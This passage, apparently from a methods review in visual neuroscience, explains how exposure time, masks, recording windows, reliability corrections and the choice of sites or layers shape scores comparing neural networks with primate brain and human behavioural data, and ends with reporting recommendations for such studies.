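fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag far behind neural activity. After a brief burst of firing, the signal takes about five seconds to peak and more than ten to fade. A burst 100 ms after a picture appears and another at 200 ms produce almost the same slow rise and fall, a tenth of a second apart. The scanner records roughly their sum, so 8 units of early activity and 2 of late activity look much like 2 and 8. Faster scanning wouldn't solve this, because the blood response is itself slow.

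Exposure time affects how much the early and late parts of a neuron's response contribute to the total. Suppose a neuron fires three times as fast during the first 100 ms of its response as it does afterwards, and its response lasts as long as the picture. With a 500 ms picture, 43% of its spikes come from the first 100 ms. With a 3-second picture, as in the Natural Scenes Dataset, only 9% do. People in that experiment also had to say whether they had seen each picture before, so memory could have influenced the later activity. A network's score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it matches the first feedforward sweep.

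Researchers can recover some of the timing information by changing the exposure or the mask between fMRI conditions, or by combining fMRI with EEG or MEG. They can also record from monkeys viewing the same pictures. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* describes recordings from 8,794 units in V1, V2 and V4 of macaques viewing 1,000 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Researchers can use such data to test whether the network layer that best matches human fMRI also best matches the monkeys' early response, their late response or neither.

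### How the recording window changes a score

An invented example shows how much the window can matter. Suppose a neuron's response to each picture has an early part and a late part. Across pictures, the two parts have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and so are the portions of them that a model can predict. Model A explains 50% of the variance in the early part and 15% in the late part.

The researcher's window combines the two parts, with weight w on the early one and 1 − w on the late one. Variance grows with the square of a weight, so model A's score is

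explained variance = (0.5w² + 0.15(1 − w)²) ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

Model B explains 40% of the early part and 30% of the late part. The table gives both models' scores.

| Weight on the early part (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 31% |

Model A scores higher than model B only when the window gives more weight to the early part of the response. When the early part's weight is w = 0.8, it supplies 94% of the variance in the combined response, so model A's poor predictions of the late part hardly lower its score.

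An ordinary choice of window can change the weight a great deal. If the early part ends at 130 ms, a window from 70 to 170 ms contains 60 ms of the early part and 40 ms of the late part, so w = 0.6. Model A scores 39% and model B 37%. Extending the window to 270 ms lowers w to 0.3, and the scores become 20% and 32%. In real neurons, the early and late parts are partly correlated, which usually makes scores less sensitive to the window.

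A benchmark's ranking can also depend on whether it tests timing. An early version of Brain-Score averaged a network's scores for predicting V4 responses, IT responses, people's choices, and the order in which IT solves pictures. CORnet-S, a recurrent network, came first with 0.471, ahead of DenseNet-169, a feedforward network, with 0.412. But feedforward networks automatically scored 0 on the timing test because they had no time course, while CORnet-S scored 0.25. Without that test, CORnet-S would have averaged 0.544, slightly below DenseNet-169's 0.549. Nayebi and colleagues instead treated a feedforward network's layers as successive moments, so such networks can score above 0 on timing.

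### Which way each choice can push a score

The window is only one of several choices that can change a score. The same choice can raise one measure and lower another.

| Choice | Possible effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A short exposure lowers people's accuracy and can hide their lead over a network. More guessing also lowers error consistency. | Test people at several exposures |
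| Mask | An early mask can raise a feedforward model's score by removing late activity that it predicts badly. It can also lower the match with deep layers. | Show the same pictures with and without the mask, and the mask alone |
| Recording window | An early window favours models that predict early responses well, and a late window favours the others. | Score the response in successive short bins |
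| Image difficulty | Pictures that one network gets wrong lower the scores of similar networks. Very easy pictures hide differences between models. | Choose pictures without using any network's errors, and report scores by difficulty |
| Reliability correction | Underestimating a neuron's reliability raises the corrected score, and overestimating it lowers the score. | Report uncorrected scores and the reliability in each bin |

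Exposure time sometimes makes no difference to a neural score. A picture's disappearance takes about 80 to 100 ms to affect IT, so a 100 ms picture and a 3-second picture give IT the same input until at least 180 ms after the picture appears. If the measurement window ends at 170 ms, both exposures should give the same score, unless earlier pictures in the series interfere. A 20 ms picture could give a different score, because its disappearance would affect IT from about 100 ms.

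Cadieu and colleagues used only one exposure time so that they could show more pictures and repeat each one more often. They cite earlier work in which decoders did almost as well with IT responses to pictures shown for 111 ms as with responses to pictures shown for 222 ms. That result supports 100 ms as a reasonable exposure time for measuring what IT represents.

A mask also produces its own response. If the same mask follows every picture, this response can't help a decoder tell the pictures apart, but it adds noise. That makes the late response less reliable, even if the mask doesn't interrupt processing of the picture. Recording the response to the mask alone would help researchers estimate this effect.

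Errors in the reliability correction matter most when responses are noisy, as they often are in short or late windows. Suppose a model with perfectly reliable predictions explains 30% of a neuron's repeatable variation. If the neuron's reliability is 0.5, the uncorrected score is 15%. Estimating the reliability as 0.4 gives a corrected score of 37.5%, and estimating it as 0.6 gives 25%. If the true reliability is 0.9, estimates of 0.8 and 1.0 give 34% and 27%. More repeats of each stimulus make the reliability estimate more precise. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* covers ways to estimate the corrected score without bias, and includes V4 recordings with typically only three to five repeats of each shape.

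Researchers also affect the score when they decide which recording sites to keep. Three studies of the macaque THINGS recordings used three different rules:

- *Multimodal Scaling Laws* kept sites with a reliability above 0.1.
- *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) kept those above 0.3.
- *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) kept only the 50 most reliable sites in each area it studied, with an average reliability of 0.92 in V1 and 0.90 in V4.

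The reliability cut-off of 0.3 removed a much larger share of sites in IT than in V1. In one monkey, 332 of 512 V1 sites passed, but only 117 of 320 IT sites did. The selection in that study did not use model predictions, so it could not directly favour sites that a model fitted well. But if researchers calculate reliability from an average over an early window, they may discard sites that respond reliably only later. The remaining sites would then make the early response seem more important than it is.

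### Why late responses can match deeper layers but fit worse

Two findings about late IT responses seem to conflict. Kar and colleagues found that AlexNet explained much less of the response after about 150 ms than at first. But in Anthes and colleagues' experiment, the later of two phases of communication from V4 to IT best matched a network's later layers. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* reports a similar progression in recordings from IT itself, where correlations with a network's early layers rose and faded faster than correlations with its deeper layers.

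Both can be true, because one finding concerns how well a layer fits and the other concerns which layer fits best. Here are some invented scores for one network:

| Time after the picture appears | Early layer explains | Deep layer explains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 45% | 40% |
| 170 ms | 10% | 20% |

The best-matching layer changes from the early one to the deep one, even though the deep layer's score falls by half. Kar and colleagues' main curve covered only the deep layer fc7, so it resembles the right-hand column. Anthes and colleagues compared many layers at each moment, which is like reading across each row.

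How researchers choose the layer can change the result. In one analysis of Brain-Score's IT recordings, researchers chose each network's layer by its score on the average response from 70 to 170 ms, then tested that layer on earlier and later responses. Networks that named objects more accurately were better at predicting responses from 190 to 210 ms, but not those from 90 to 110 ms. This fits the idea that late responses contain more of the complex features that accurate networks learn. However, the layer chosen from the average may not be the best match at either time.

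The measures also differ in that explained variance uses weights fitted to each neuron, while RSA, as Anthes and colleagues used it, fits none. Suppose half of a neuron's late variation separates dogs from cars, and the other half separates individual dogs from each other and individual cars from each other. A deep layer that represents only the two categories can explain at most 50% of that neuron's variation. But RSA may still show a strong match if the responses of the whole population differ mainly by category.

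Measures can also disagree about whether a gap between networks and brains remains. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI responses from ten people who watched 3-second videos. With fitted linear predictions, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's responses did in almost every visual region. With RSA, they found no similar signs that the networks had reached this level. Both measures used responses that fMRI had already blended over time, so neither result shows that the networks match the brain's time course.

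The choice of pictures probably explains some of the conflict too. Kar and colleagues included many that AlexNet got wrong, which lowers its fit to late responses. Anthes and colleagues chose photographs with a prominent named object and few other objects, so a network's deepest layers should usually represent the right object. Difficult pictures can't explain all of the conflict, though, because AlexNet's predictions also got worse over time for Kar and colleagues' control images.

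As Rong and colleagues' EEG results suggested, late responses may also contain information that object-naming networks don't learn. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (Jozwik et al., 2023) compared networks with features that people had labelled in the pictures. In human MEG, the networks best explained activity in lower visual areas, starting at 66 ms, while the labelled features best explained activity in higher areas, starting at 146 ms. A deep layer could therefore match the late response better than an early layer and still miss much of what people see in the picture.

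Researchers could distinguish these explanations in one experiment by recording responses to easy and difficult images, then calculating explained variance and RSA for every layer in every 10 ms bin. If the best layer becomes deeper over time while its explained variance falls, even for easy images, the two findings are compatible and don't depend on selecting difficult images. If explained variance no longer falls when every layer is included, Kar and colleagues' choice of fc7 probably caused the decline.

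### Should people and networks face the same limits?

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system can do in principle from what it does under particular conditions. A person and a network with the same underlying ability might perform differently because only one of them has blurred vision, limited time or a restricted choice of answers. He recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like ones, or adapting the task to suit each.

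Experimenters can make people more like feedforward networks by limiting viewing time, as Geirhos and colleagues did with distorted pictures in 2018. With more time, people might outperform a network because they can move their eyes or check a guess, rather than because they process a single view better.

Cadieu and colleagues could record from only a small sample of noisy IT sites, so they limited the networks to match, reducing each one to the same number of units and adding matching noise. This correction lowered the best network's score on their measure of how well a representation separates categories from above 0.5 to below 0.35, about the same as IT's. They estimated that their artificial noise hurt the networks slightly more than real noise would have. Without the correction, the network would have seemed much better than IT, mainly because the researchers could observe all of its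 units but only a tiny part of the monkey's brain.

Matching limits on measurement in this way is fairly uncontroversial, because nobody thinks a monkey has only 80 noisy IT sites. Limiting viewing time is harder to justify, because people normally have more time, and using it well is part of their ability. If people and networks perform alike once that time is taken away, the experiment may have hidden what the network lacks. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, raise a related concern about neural data. They argue that brief pictures and time-averaged responses leave out much of natural vision, in which objects and eyes move, and that models with similar scores may behave very differently over time.

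Ollikka and colleagues' results with rotated objects illustrate both positions. People barely outperformed networks at 40 ms, so a researcher who tested only that exposure could have concluded that the two recognise rotated objects about equally well. Testing only with unlimited viewing would not have shown how much people's advantage depends on time.

A short exposure also limits the person and the network differently. It leaves the person with an unknown amount of recurrence, while the network completes all its layers, whether it has eight or 152. If the mask damages the feedforward signal, it also puts the person at a disadvantage, unless the experimenter gives the network the mask too.

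Whether a time limit is fair depends on the research question. To test whether a network is a good model of the brain's first feedforward sweep, researchers should compare it with the earliest neural responses; behavioural tests with a time limit are a rough substitute. To test whether a network can recognise what people recognise, they should give people enough time. To explain any difference between people and the network, they need to test people both with and without the limit, because how people's lead changes with more time is more informative than either result alone.

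### What to report and what to vary

Readers can judge an alignment score only if they know which responses it covers. A study should report:

- the exposure, the SOA and what appeared between pictures, including the kind of mask
- how the researchers checked the timing, since home monitors can keep a picture visible for longer than intended
- the recording window for each brain area and the typical delay before that area responds
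- how they chose pictures, recording sites and network layers, and which part of the response they used for each choice
- uncorrected scores, corrected scores and the number of repeats
- for a network with a time course, how its steps or layers correspond to milliseconds.

A light sensor on the screen can check the timing of the pictures. *Noninvasive precision modulation* showed a signal in the corner of the screen with each picture and used the sensor to align the neural recordings with that signal.

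Several of the most useful checks need no new experiment. Researchers who have the full time course can calculate scores in successive bins as well as for the whole window, and can repeat the analysis with a window that starts or ends 20 ms later. If the ranking of two networks reverses, neither has a general advantage. Predicting one animal's responses from another's in the same bins would show whether a score falls because the network fails or because activity differs between individuals.

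The macaque THINGS recordings can also be used to check for interference between pictures, because Papale and colleagues recorded each picture's position in its series of four. The first picture has no recent predecessor, so if scores for first pictures differ from those for later ones, forward masking or adaptation may be affecting the results.

Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues recommend measures such as dynamic RSA for comparing whole time courses. These measures test when and how a representation changes, as well as what it contains. They suit networks that have their own time course. For a feedforward network, researchers would first have to assign its layers to moments in time, and they should test more than one assignment.

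New experiments should vary at least the exposure and the mask. For example, researchers could show the same easy and difficult pictures for 50 and 200 ms, each with and without a mask, and record people's choices and neural activity. They should leave enough time between trials for the response to one picture to fade before the next appears. If a network matches people only in the masked 50 ms condition, the match depends on the time limit. The neural recordings would help show whether the mask removed only late activity or also damaged the response before feedback could have arrived.
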